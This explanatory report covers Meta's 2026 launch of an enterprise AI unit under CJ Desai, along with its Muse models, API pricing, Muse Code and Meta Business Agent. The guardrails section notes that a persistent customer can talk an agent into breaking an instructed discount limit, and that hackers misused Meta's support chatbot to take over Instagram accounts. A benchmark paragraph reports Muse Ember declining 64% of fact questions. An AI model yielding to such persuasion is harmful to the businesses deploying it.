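# Meta's entry into enterprise AI against OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

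## What Meta launched in September 2026

Meta Enterprise Platform is the unit of Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, that sells artificial intelligence (AI) to other companies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced it on 28 September 2026 and hired Chirantan "CJ" Desai, then chief executive of the database company MongoDB, to run it. The unit competes in enterprise AI, the market for AI models, agents and tools that organisations buy for their own work, where OpenAI, Google and Microsoft already sell to the same customers. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision.

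Meta still earns most of its revenue from advertising, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Is Coming for Enterprise AI*. PYMNTS also reported that Meta's plans for 2026 include up to $145 billion of capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres. In *Meta launches enterprise AI platform to drive business opportunities*, Hutchinson (2026) interpreted the launch as partly an attempt to find another source of income to help offset the rising cost of AI.

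Zuckerberg's post described the unit as "the next major pillar of our business". As Dina (2026) reported in *“Next major pillar”: Zuckerberg launches Meta Enterprise Platform*, he named four products that it would offer first:

- The Muse agent, a personal agent for tasks such as shopping, booking travel, sending emails and making payments.
- Meta Business Agent, which answers a company's customers on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram.
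- The Muse API, a paid interface through which developers send requests to Muse models (Meta's family of AI models) from their own software.
- Muse Code, an agent that writes and edits computer programs.

Meta had released all four over the preceding months, so the news that day was the unit itself, the person in charge of it, and Zuckerberg's decision to rank it beside the company's main businesses.

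Deutscher (2026), in *Meta hires MongoDB CEO CJ Desai to lead new enterprise AI business*, observed that Meta had shared few details. Launch-day reports included no price list for companies, no release date for a corporate version of the Muse agent and no named customer. Meta does plan to release a security feature, Muse Confidential VM, before the end of 2026. A VM, or virtual machine, is a walled-off computer simulated in software. Deutscher writes that the feature isolates each copy of the Muse agent so thoroughly that Meta itself cannot read the contents.

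### From a memo in May to a business unit in September

Meta had been reorganising for enterprise sales since at least the spring. On 18 May its chief people officer, Janelle Gale, told staff in a memo that about 7,000 of them would move into four new AI organisations, including one called Enterprise Solutions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the memo, citing Bloomberg, in the same week that Meta laid off roughly 8,000 people. On 27 May Jyoti Mann of The Information described a second memo, in which Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, said Enterprise Solutions would place engineers and product managers inside large corporate customers. Both reports are based on internal memos that reporters obtained. It is unclear from the September launch coverage whether Enterprise Solutions would now report to Desai.

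Meta Business Agent was the first of the four products to reach a wide market. On 3 June, Meta (2026) opened it to businesses of all sizes worldwide and said more than a million were already using one on WhatsApp and Messenger. Businesses could start for free, with paid subscriptions to follow "in the coming months", so the figure does not show how many would pay.

In Meta's second-quarter results on 29 July, Zuckerberg said he saw "entirely new enterprise opportunities" in AI (Meta, 2026). The results help to explain his interest. Revenue had grown 28% in a year, but costs and expenses had grown 55%, and operating income had fallen 8%. On the accompanying earnings call, Meta told analysts that its Muse Spark 1.1 model was available through a new public API (Meta, 2026). The company was also building features to make the model easier for enterprises to adopt, and said personal agents would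 come soon.

Fortune (2026) noted in its report on the July call that the personal assistant Zuckerberg was describing did not yet exist. Meta released Muse Code in August. On 8 September, six weeks after the call, it announced the Muse agent, which runs on models developed under its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026) reported that the agent was available at first only in the United States, with paid plans.

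Meta Enterprise Platform followed 20 days later. The sequence is a little odd, because Meta set up a team to install its AI tools at large companies before it had released Muse Code or the Muse agent, and then offered companies the agent after less than three weeks of public use. So short a period can show that consumers are curious about a product, but it reveals little about how the product behaves with a company's files, permissions and payment systems.

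### CJ Desai

Desai holds the new post of chief enterprise platform officer and reports directly to Zuckerberg. Varghese and Singh (2026) report in *Meta taps MongoDB CEO Desai to drive enterprise AI push* that his job is to turn Meta's AI technology into products and services that companies can deploy for their own businesses. He had led MongoDB for about 11 months, and its shares fell sharply on news of his departure. Dev Ittycheria, who ran the company for 11 years before him, returned as interim CEO.

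Desai has spent most of his career selling technology to organisations. He began at Oracle, where he worked on the team that launched its first cloud service. He held several posts at Symantec, a security software company, from 2004, and joined EMC, a data storage company, in 2013, where he ran a division for emerging technologies. These dates come from his MSCI director profile, *Chirantan "CJ" Desai*. In December 2016 he became chief product officer at ServiceNow, whose software large organisations use to route requests and routine work between departments. He became chief operating officer in January 2022 and added the title of president a year later.

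Desai's time at ServiceNow is the part of his record most relevant to the new job. When MongoDB (2025) announced his appointment as chief executive, it credited him with helping ServiceNow grow from $1.5 billion to more than $10 billion in annualised revenue without relying on acquisitions. MongoDB had reason to be generous with credit, but the growth was large, and Desai was in charge of the product for the first five years of it.

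Desai resigned from ServiceNow in July 2024, after an internal investigation found that the hiring of the US Army's former chief information officer had violated company policy. According to ServiceNow's regulatory filing, quoted in CRN's *ServiceNow*, he cooperated fully and maintained that he had not intentionally broken the policy. He then led product and engineering at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and took over at MongoDB on 10 November 2025.

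Desai's background suggests that Zuckerberg wants someone to package and sell what Meta's researchers have already built. Wang's group makes the models. Desai's job is closer to his work at ServiceNow. He has to decide what large organisations will accept as a finished product and build the parts they insist on. His time at MongoDB was too short to show much about him as a chief executive.

Making his case for the job on LinkedIn, Desai wrote that Meta has "a rare advantage", Dina reported. He was referring to its technology and its existing customers, who include millions of advertisers and hundreds of millions of businesses. His argument about reach is strongest for Meta Business Agent, because a shop that already talks to its customers on WhatsApp needs only to switch the agent on. It is weaker for Muse Code and the Muse API, because the person who buys advertisements on Instagram is seldom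 the person who chooses a company's programming tools.

### How companies pay for AI

Enterprise AI vendors charge in three main ways, which differ in who bears the risk when an agent does more work or does it badly.

With token pricing, the vendor charges for the tokens that go into a model and the tokens that come out. A token is a unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one. With seat pricing, the customer pays a subscription for each employee with access, usually at a monthly rate. With pricing by results, the customer pays for each finished piece of work, such as a complaint that the agent settles without passing it to a person.

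An invented example shows how far apart these can lie. A retailer has 50 support staff and receives 20,000 customer enquiries a month.

- With seats at $40 each, it pays $2,000 a month.
- With tokens at $3 per million, and an agent that gets through 30,000 tokens on each enquiry, it uses 600 million tokens and pays $1,800.
- With a charge of $1 for each enquiry that the agent settles alone, and half of the enquiries settled, it pays $10,000.

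If the agent uses twice as many tokens for the same outcome, the token bill doubles to $3,600. The per-result and per-seat bills stay the same because the vendor absorbs the extra computing cost. If the agent instead gets worse and settles only a quarter of the enquiries, the per-result bill falls to $5,000, while a customer who pays by the token still pays for the failures. And if the agent is so good that the retailer needs only 25 support staff, a vendor that charges by the seat loses half its income from that retailer.

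Software investors have worried about that last case for some time. In January 2026, The Information reported fears that agents would erode per-seat subscriptions. Over the previous year, shares in Salesforce, Workday, HubSpot, Adobe and ServiceNow had fallen by between 29% and 58%. Desai knows the older model well from ServiceNow, where subscriptions made up $2.54 billion of the $2.63 billion in revenue in his last full quarter, according to CRN.

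Token pricing has its own weakness because it measures activity rather than progress. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, warned staff about this in an April memo on their use of AI tools. "All motion is not progress and token usage alone is not a measure," he wrote, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Embedding Engineers With Customers to Push AI Adoption*. Some Amazon employees had reportedly been running unnecessary AI tasks to meet internal usage targets. Customers that pay by the token have to watch for the same behavior among their own employees.

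Meta appears to be mixing pricing methods. Particle.news' *Meta Launches Business Agent Across WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger* describes a plan to charge large customers of Meta Business Agent by the token and also to sell subscriptions. Meta has not announced what employers would pay for the Muse agent or whether it would charge them by the seat.

### The layers of the market

Enterprise AI products also differ in what the customer gets and how much work the customer still has to do. The table lists the layers from most basic to most complete.

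| Layer | What the customer buys | Meta's products at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Time on chips in another company's data centre | None of the four |
| Models | Access to a model, for use inside the customer's own software | Muse API |
| Agent platforms | Software to build, connect, authorise and monitor agents | Part of Meta Business Agent |
| Finished applications | A tool that staff or customers can use more or less as it comes | Muse agent, Muse Code, Meta Business Agent |

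Three of the four products are finished applications, each for a different kind of buyer. Muse Code is for programmers, and Meta Business Agent is for whoever handles sales and customer service. The Muse agent is harder to fit into a company because Meta designed it for one person at a time. Each user gets a separate virtual machine with its own browser, and Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that each person decides how much access the agent has. In most workplaces an administrator makes that decision for everybody. A corporate version would presumably need to allow that, and to show employers what the agent did as well as what it was allowed to do.

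Meta's range looks thinnest in agent platforms, despite the new unit's name. In June, together with Meta Business Agent, the company introduced a platform that lets businesses customise their agents, set rules for them and connect them to hundreds of outside systems, such as Shopify for online shops and Zendesk for customer support. Those agents serve a company's customers, starting in Meta's messaging apps. A bank that wants agents to reconcile accounts or check contracts needs a more general platform, such as OpenAI's Frontier.

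Meta's launch did not include computing power. On a follow-up call with analysts after the July results, Meta (2026) had listed compute, along with business agents and an API, among the enterprise offerings it was considering. According to Fortune, Zuckerberg said it would be foolish to sell all of Meta's computing power for a short-term profit, and that he expected "a significantly higher margin on selling intelligence".

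A company that rents out chips earns the going rate for them. If it runs its own model on them and sells the output, it can also charge for whatever the model does better or more cheaply than others. But this higher margin is expected, not assured. A tenant pays for the chips whatever model it runs, while Meta earns the premium only if companies choose Muse models over those of OpenAI, Google and other rivals, at a price above what the models cost to run.

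## Muse models, the Muse API and Muse Code

Meta sells access to Muse models through the Muse API, which its developer site calls the Meta Model API. With each request, a developer's program sends Meta instructions, any files the model needs and, in a long conversation, the earlier exchanges. Meta runs the model in its own data centres, returns an answer and bills by the token.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists prices for the general-purpose model that Meta released in September 2026. A million tokens cost $1.25 for input, $0.15 for cached input and $4.25 for output. Output costs the most because a model can read a prompt in one pass but has to write its answer one token at a time. Cached input costs the least because it is text that the model processed in a recent request and does not have to process again. A program written for OpenAI's interface can send its requests to Meta with few changes,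 so developers can easily try Muse models or stop using them.

modelcompare.dev's *Muse Spark 1.1* uses a realistic job for its cost estimates. At each step an agent sends 12,000 input tokens, mostly the history of its work so far, and gets back 600 tokens containing its next move. A thousand steps use 12 million input tokens, which cost $15.00 at the price of Muse Spark 1.3, and 600,000 output tokens, which cost $2.55. The bill is $17.55.

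The table below compares the cost of the same job on five models. Muse Wonder is the most capable model Meta sells through the API. Its prices come from *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Muse Ember is a small model Meta released in November to compete with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The prices of all three small models come from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). The last column is calculated as if 10,000 of the 12,000 input tokens at each step came from the cache, and it excludes any fee for storing text there.

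| Model | Prices as of | Input | Cached input | Output | 1,000 steps, no cache | 1,000 steps, mostly cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $60.00 | $22.00 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | $1.25 | $0.15 | $4.25 | $17.55 | $6.55 |
| Muse Ember | November 2026 | $0.10 | $0.004 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.54 |
| GPT-6 Luna | November 2026 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.60 |
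| Claude Haiku 5.5 | November 2026 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.60 |

Models with the same price per token can produce very different bills, because some use far more tokens than others for the same work. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that Muse Ember used roughly a third as many output tokens as Claude Haiku 5.5. If Haiku used 1,800 output tokens a step and Muse Ember used 600, the mostly cached job would cost $1.20 on Haiku and $0.54 on Muse Ember. The measured gap was proportionally wider, at $0.41 a task for Haiku and $0.14 for Muse Ember.

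Meta initially charged less than its rivals. When it opened the API in July with Muse Spark 1.1, output tokens cost $25 per million on Claude Opus 4.8, $30 on GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 on Claude Fable 5, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. The 600,000 output tokens in the example would have cost $15 to $30 on those models and $2.55 on Meta's. Zuckerberg called the other labs' pricing "very extreme". All three models were more capable than Muse Spark 1.1, so the comparison slightly overstates Meta's price advantage.

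Muse Wonder, released three months later, costs more than three times as much as Muse Spark for input and nearly five times as much for output. SnipVote's *Meta releases its first frontier model, Muse Wonder* (2026), a digest of a TechCrunch report, puts its price in line with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so the $60 job would cost about the same from OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta is still cheap in the middle of its range, but its best model on the API costs about as much as competing models.

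### A discount in exchange for data

Meta charges much less for Muse Spark 1.3 on its "contributor" tier. Customers on this tier allow Meta to train future models on their prompts and the answers, according to its documentation. Input costs $0.10 per million tokens and output $0.20, which cuts the bill for the example job from $17.55 to $1.32. LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* also lists a lower limit of 100 requests a minute for each team, compared with 3,000 on the standard tier.

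Tunguz, an investor who writes about software, likens the arrangement to advertising, because users provide data in exchange for something that would otherwise cost money. Tunguz also says enterprise sales are harder because corporate contracts and compliance rules forbid vendors to train models on customer data. A start-up can build a prototype on the contributor tier, but a bank that wants to process loan applications will almost certainly have to pay the standard price.

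### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Meta released the first Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Wang's team had built it over nine months, and it went straight into the Meta AI app and website, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported. Developers could not yet buy access. The model's main achievement was making Meta competitive again after the disappointing Llama 4, released in April 2025. Muse Spark scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that this put Muse Spark in the top five, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its weak point was knowledge work, which matters to companies. It scored 1,427 on GDPval-AA, a test of such work, while GPT-5.4 scored 1,676.

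VentureBeat reported Meta's claim that Muse Spark reasons with less than a tenth of the computing power that Llama 4 Maverick needed. Part of the reduction came from training that penalised the model for reasoning too long. If the claim is true, it helps explain how Meta could charge so little in July.

Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July, after a delay to the developer platform that The Wall Street Journal reported in June. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, by the software developer Willison (2026), noted that it was the first Muse Spark model with an API. Weiss's *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (2026) reported Meta's claim that it surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An independent evaluation, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), gave it a score of 51, level with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna but behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at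 59.

By September, Meta had nearly caught up with the leading AI developers. Wang told Axios that Muse Spark 1.3, released on September 2, was "very competitive with frontier models", meaning the most capable models available at the time (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026). Artificial Analysis gave it 62 on its Intelligence Index, third behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). That score was for the model's highest reasoning setting, which only Meta's partners could use at first. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) that it was withholding the setting from other customers until it had finished more safety tests.

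The early weakness in knowledge work had shrunk by then. On a newer version of GDPval-AA, Meta lists 1,754 for Muse Spark 1.3, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,710 and behind Claude Opus 5 at 1,824. LiteLLM relays Meta's internal finding that the new model used about 25% fewer tokens than Muse Spark 1.2. Because Meta kept the price per token the same, customers effectively got a price cut as well.

Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October, two weeks after announcing its enterprise unit. Meta calls it "a frontier model" in *Muse Wonder* (2026); the phrase "first frontier model" comes from TechCrunch's headline. The company promotes it for long-running agents, and its training is meant to help it remember details across conversations and keep working when it meets an obstacle. Anyone with API access can buy Muse Wonder, but only Muse Code subscribers can use the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full.

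Launch-day coverage made it easy to confuse the two versions. The headline score of 56 belonged to Muse Wonder Full, which companies cannot buy to put inside their own software. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported that this score put the model above GPT-6 Astra at 53 and below only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Access | Input / output price | Intelligence Index |
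|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Meta AI app and website | None | 52 (April), 43 (July) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July | Muse API | $1.25 / $4.25 | 51 (July) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Muse API, Muse Code | $1.25 / $4.25 | 62 (September) |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Muse API, Muse Code | $4.00 / $20.00 | 44 (November) |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Paid Muse Code plans | Subscription only | 56 (October) |
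| Muse Ember | November | Muse API, Muse Code | $0.10 / $0.50 | 36 (November) |

Artificial Analysis keeps replacing old tests with harder ones, so the scores show a model's standing in a given month but don't measure progress from one row to the next. The first Muse Spark's score fell nine points between April and July, even though the model hadn't changed.

### Where Muse Wonder ranks now

Meta does much worse on the latest version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced this version on 27 October and bases 60% of the score on private test sets or questions whose answers developers cannot see. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 57, Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder a score of 44.

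Muse Wonder trails Opus 5.5 by 14 points and Gemini 4 Argon by six. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon have since taken the top three places, in that order, so Muse Wonder is probably further behind the leader now.

It is unclear how much of the fall from 56 to 44 is due to the new tests, because Muse Wonder Full earned the earlier score and Muse Wonder the later one. The difference between the two versions could account for a good part of the fall. The change in tests did not lower every model's score, as GPT-6 Astra gained four points and Opus 5.5 stayed the same. The 44 is more useful to API customers because it is the score of the model on sale.

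Muse Ember, the small model, may be Meta's better offer to businesses. It costs $0.14 for each task in the index, about a fiftieth of Muse Wonder's $6.95, and scores eight points lower. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, both score about 68%, level with GPT-6 Astra. But on a test of facts, Muse Ember answered only 21% of the questions correctly, mostly because it declined to answer 64%. That would be a serious fault in a research assistant, but it matters less in an agent that processes invoices, where the facts come from the company's own records and an invented answer does more harm than a refusal.

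### From Llama downloads to paid requests

Meta published the weights of its earlier models, the Llama family. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could run Llama without sending requests to Meta, and could train it further on their own data. Many developers built products this way. Meta ended the practice of publishing weights when it released Muse Spark in April, and *Life After Llama* reported concern among those developers.

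A company that pays per request does not need specialised chips, staff to keep a model running or a forecast of how much capacity it will use. It can also switch to a better model by changing a line in its software, which mattered in a year when Meta released several.

A company that chooses that convenience gives up control. Its prompts and documents leave its own systems, so it has to trust Meta's promises about what happens to them. It cannot change the weights. Meta can raise prices, alter a model or withdraw it, and a process that depended on the old model's behaviour may stop working. A company that downloads a model's weights can keep them unchanged for as long as it wants. A hospital or defence contractor may value that control more than several points on a benchmark.

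Meta partly reversed course on 15 October, three days after it launched Muse Wonder, by releasing the weights of Muse Spark Open. This is Muse Spark 1.2 under another name, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Customers can once again train a Meta model on their own data and run it on their own machines, though its 816 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) require substantial hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two linked Apple Mac Studios with a terabyte of memory between them.

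The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, but possibly not all, use the model for free, so a large company would want its lawyers to read the terms before building on it.

Meta seems to have settled on publishing the weights of an older model while charging for its newest. Muse Spark 1.2 was ten weeks old when its weights came out, and Meta had already released both Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang cited security and performance as reasons to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Meta also has an obvious commercial reason, because once a model's weights are public, other companies can sell it by the token, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Zuckerberg's hope of a higher margin on "selling intelligence" depends on Meta keeping a model that others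 cannot host.

### Where developers can get the models

In July, developers could use the API only through Meta's public preview or through OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives them many companies' models through one account. A notice on OpenRouter restricted Muse Spark 1.1 to users in the United States. Multinational companies that needed a model for their European or Indian offices could therefore do little more than experiment with it.

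More channels have since opened. modelcompare.dev lists 11 providers for Muse Spark 1.1, including gateways run by the internet infrastructure companies Cloudflare and Vercel, which both charge Meta's price. A gateway lets a company manage several AI suppliers through one connection and one bill, but it does not provide a second source of the model, because Meta still controls the supply.

Muse Spark Open brought the larger change for corporate buyers. Hosting companies such as Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq and Baseten run it on their own computers and sell access. According to Meta, customers can also download the weights through Amazon SageMaker AI, Google Cloud Model Garden and Microsoft Foundry Models. Large companies often already have contracts and spending commitments with those three cloud providers and have reviewed their security, so they can adopt the model without approving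 a new supplier. Google and Microsoft therefore help distribute Meta's model, even though they compete with Meta for these customers.

Muse Wonder has not been as widely available. *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* listed Meta as the model's only provider the day after launch. Muse Ember was also available only through Meta's API and Muse Code when Artificial Analysis tested it in November.

### Muse Code

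Meta launched Muse Code in beta on 5 August with Muse Spark 1.2 (Campbell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse Code, its take on a coding agent*). It runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. When a programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, Muse Code plans the changes, edits the files and checks whether the result works.

According to *Meta launches Muse Code coding agent* (Davison, 2026), Muse Code divides larger jobs among several subagents. Meta's developer guides describe a similar technique for the API, in which each subagent works in a separate copy of the code so that they do not overwrite each other's changes.

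Meta sells Muse Code by subscription. The plans that include Muse Wonder Full are "Power", at $50 a month, and "Maximum", at $200, according to Le Fil IA's *Meta lance Muse Wonder et Muse Wonder Full* (2026), an automated summary of a MarkTechPost article. At those rates, a team of 100 programmers would pay $5,000 to $20,000 a month. For comparison, $50 of Muse Wonder usage through the API buys about 2,300 of the mostly cached agent steps in the earlier example.

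Muse Code's main rivals are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Meta has one good independent result against them, though it covers only the cheap end of the market. Artificial Analysis tested each company's small model in that company's own tool. Muse Ember in Muse Code scored 46, Claude Haiku 5.5 in Claude Code 37 and GPT-6 Luna in Codex 31. Muse Ember gained its lead on questions about existing code and on terminal tasks. It trailed Haiku on FrontierCode, which measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the agent's changes. FrontierCode may be the most important test for a company with years of old code to maintain.

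The evidence for Meta's best coding model comes from Meta's own comparisons and is mixed. Le Fil IA reports that Muse Wonder Full scored 79.0 on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 74. On ProgramBench, however, the ordinary Muse Wonder scored 50.0, compared with 70.5 for Opus 5.5. Muse Wonder Full came first on six of the 14 tests Meta chose to publish.

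Meta has said little about how many people use Muse Code. In its September post on Muse Spark 1.3, Meta referred to "months of broad adoption" of Muse Code and the API but gave no figures. "Months" overstates the time, since Muse Code was then four weeks old and the API less than eight.

Muse Code can run on a company's own computers, which could appeal to companies that refuse to send their code to an outside supplier. Meta ran it with Muse Spark Open entirely on Mac Studios and used it to fix bugs and add features in Ice Cubes, an open-source app for the social network Mastodon. A company that works this way gives up Muse Wonder, and Meta earns nothing from the tokens.

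## Meta's agents for businesses

Meta's two agents could be on opposite sides of the same sale, with Meta Business Agent responding to customers for the shop and the Muse agent buying for the customer. Meta already charges businesses for Meta Business Agent and plans to take a fee on purchases people make through the Muse agent.

### From a customer's message to a booking

Meta uses the name Meta Business Agent for two products, according to *Meta Business Agent complete guide for WhatsApp API users* by 360dialog, a company that connects businesses to WhatsApp. One runs inside the WhatsApp Business app and is meant for small firms. The other is the Meta Business Agent Platform, which a company's developers set up through APIs.

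According to Meta's documentation, a company setting up an agent on the platform first provides business information, answers to common questions, websites and files, which the agent uses to reply. The company then writes "skills", which are instructions about tone and priorities. To let the agent do more than talk, developers also connect it to the company's own systems. An API connection lets the agent look up or change information, such as a slot in an appointment book. A webhook, an automatic notice from one program to another, alerts it to events such as a payment. The company can send the agent test messages before making it available to customers.

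Once the company switches it on, the agent becomes the "primary responder" on that WhatsApp number, according to 360dialog's *Meta Business Agent*.

Suppose a customer writes to a bicycle shop on a Sunday evening to ask for a brake repair that week. The agent finds the price in the shop's files, requests the free slots from the booking system, and offers Tuesday at ten. She accepts, the agent books the slot, and a webhook reports that her deposit has arrived. If the shop had uploaded its files but connected no other systems, the agent could still have quoted the price, but it couldn't have checked whether Tuesday was free.

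A business can upload a price list in minutes, but somebody has to build the connection to its booking system. According to 360dialog's *Known limitations*, the platform does not yet accept connectors based on MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for linking AI to other software. A company that has built such connectors for its other agents therefore can't simply reuse them.

In *Conversations 2026*, the post that introduced the agent, Meta says the business decides when a member of staff steps into a conversation. On the platform, the agent can pass control to the company's own software when a specified event occurs, so the bicycle shop could send any conversation that mentions an accident straight to the manager. Wati, which sells competing WhatsApp tools, says the more limited app version cannot take payments or hand a conversation to a particular colleague.

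Handovers on the platform can also be awkward. Companies that use it through 360dialog do not yet receive a handover notice, so their software has to infer who is handling a conversation from the route its messages take. If the software gets this wrong, the customer could get two answers or none.

The next morning, the agent can brief the owner on overnight chats. Meta started with a select group of businesses and plans to add market research and "competitive intelligence". Meta will have to decide where that intelligence comes from, since it also runs agents for the shop's competitors.

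### What the platform adds for large companies

Meta promises larger businesses "controls, guardrails and measurement". A company can impose a rule on an agent in two ways. It can give the agent an instruction, such as "never offer more than 10% off", which a language model will usually obey, though a persistent customer may persuade it to break the rule. The stronger option is to build the limit into the connected system, so that the company's order software rejects any discount above 10% whatever the agent has promised. A large company will want this second kind of limit on anything that costs money. When hackers used Meta's own support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts in June, Gleit blamed a faulty check in the system underneath it.

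Measuring an agent's performance matters more as volume grows. If an agent gives a wrong answer in one of every 200 conversations, a shop with ten chats a day will see a mistake about every three weeks and may dismiss it as bad luck, while a bank with 100,000 chats a day will have 500 mistakes a day. Meta's documentation provides for evaluating the agent's performance before and after it goes live, which is the minimum such a bank would need.

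Meta also plans to place engineers from its Enterprise Solutions team with customers. Reuters' *Meta enters enterprise AI race with new business agent* (2026) reported that these engineers would focus on business agents at first, and that the team was also working on agents for a company's internal functions. Gleit told Reuters that she was trying to combine several agents Meta had built separately, including its support bot and an assistant for advertisers. Small businesses had told her they wanted one place for everything.

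### A million businesses

In January, Meta reported more than a million weekly conversations between people and business AIs, according to EcommerceBytes' *Facebook Founder Sees Agentic Shopping as an Ecommerce Opportunity*. On 29 July, Zuckerberg instead gave the number of businesses, saying in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* that more than a million were using the agents every week to talk to customers or complete sales.

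The two figures are hard to compare because one counts businesses and the other counts conversations. If a million businesses each had one conversation a week, the total would only match January's. Use has almost certainly grown far beyond that, but a count of businesses can't show how far. The number of businesses also barely changed over the summer, at least as Meta rounds it. The company had already claimed more than a million in June, when, as Reuters pointed out, those businesses were using earlier chatbot versions.

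On the same July call, Zuckerberg said hundreds of millions of small businesses were on Meta's platforms, so the million using an agent made up less than 1% of the possible market.

All these counts date from when the agent was free. Meta began charging on 1 August, and the number of businesses that kept their agents on after that date would be a much better guide to demand. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), which covers Meta's next results, gives a user count for the Muse agent but none for Meta Business Agent.

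### Movida

Meta's most detailed customer story is about Movida, a Brazilian car rental company with nearly 400 locations. Movida put a Business Agent on WhatsApp to handle a whole booking in one conversation, from choosing a car to getting a price and paying. A returning customer could finish in as few as three messages.

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said on the July call that daily bookings through WhatsApp over one month were 44% higher than in the same period a year earlier. She also said the agent resolved 85% of WhatsApp conversations without help from staff.

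The 44% rise covers only bookings made through WhatsApp. If Movida had been taking 1,000 bookings a day, 100 of them through WhatsApp, the rise would mean 44 more WhatsApp bookings. But if those 44 customers would otherwise have booked on the website, Movida would still be taking 1,000 bookings a day and would have gained no business, though it might have saved some money or pleased some customers.

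Over the same year, Movida may also have advertised its WhatsApp number more heavily, cut its prices or had a good season. To separate the agent's effect from these, Movida would need a control group. For a month, it could send a random half of the people who message it to the agent and the other half to its previous service, then compare how many in each half rent a car through any channel. Li did not describe such a test. Both figures come from Movida, and Meta chose the example.

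The 85% has a different problem, which is that "resolved" may include some customers who gave up in irritation, unless Movida checked what happened to people afterwards. Those customers stop writing, just as customers who get a booking do. Meta also gave no equivalent figure for the year before, which would not have been zero if Movida already had a simple chatbot.

Movida's results are believable because car rental is close to ideal for an agent. Customers want one of a few standard products, the company's systems track which cars are free, and Brazilian customers are likely to have WhatsApp open already. The results are weak evidence of how well an agent would handle disputed insurance claims.

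### From free use to a charge per token

After the free period, Meta began charging by the token. According to its *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform*, the rate is $2.00 per million tokens worldwide, cached tokens are free, and a message typically uses 20,000 tokens or more. A typical message therefore costs at least 4 cents. A conversation with five agent replies would cost at least 20 cents, and a retailer with 20,000 such conversations a month would pay at least $4,000.

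Meta's price of 4 cents, which includes delivering the message, looks reasonable beside its own API. If 19,800 of those 20,000 tokens were input, the same reply from Muse Spark 1.3 would cost about 2.6 cents, but the business would also have to build the agent and pay for delivery.

That bundling gives Meta an advantage over other companies that sell agents for WhatsApp. Meta says a business with a third-party agent typically pays twice, once for the AI and once for delivery. The delivery charge became more important on 1 October, when Meta resumed charging for each service message, the category that covers ordinary replies to customers (Meta, *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform*, 2026). Even a rival with a better agent has to send its replies through Meta's app at Meta's price. According to SleekFlow, another vendor of customer-messaging software,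 small shops that answer by hand in the WhatsApp Business app can still do so for free and pay only for replies sent by an agent.

Meta now also sells subscriptions under the name Meta One, and in September it added tiers for businesses, creators and heavy users of AI. Meta One prices range from $2.99 to $499 a month, according to Bell (2026) in *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'*.

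### Payment by results

Zuckerberg told analysts in July that Meta would make more of these products resemble its advertising system, "where businesses only pay us when we achieve results for them". Over time, he said, this would let Meta run "an efficient auction over our compute".

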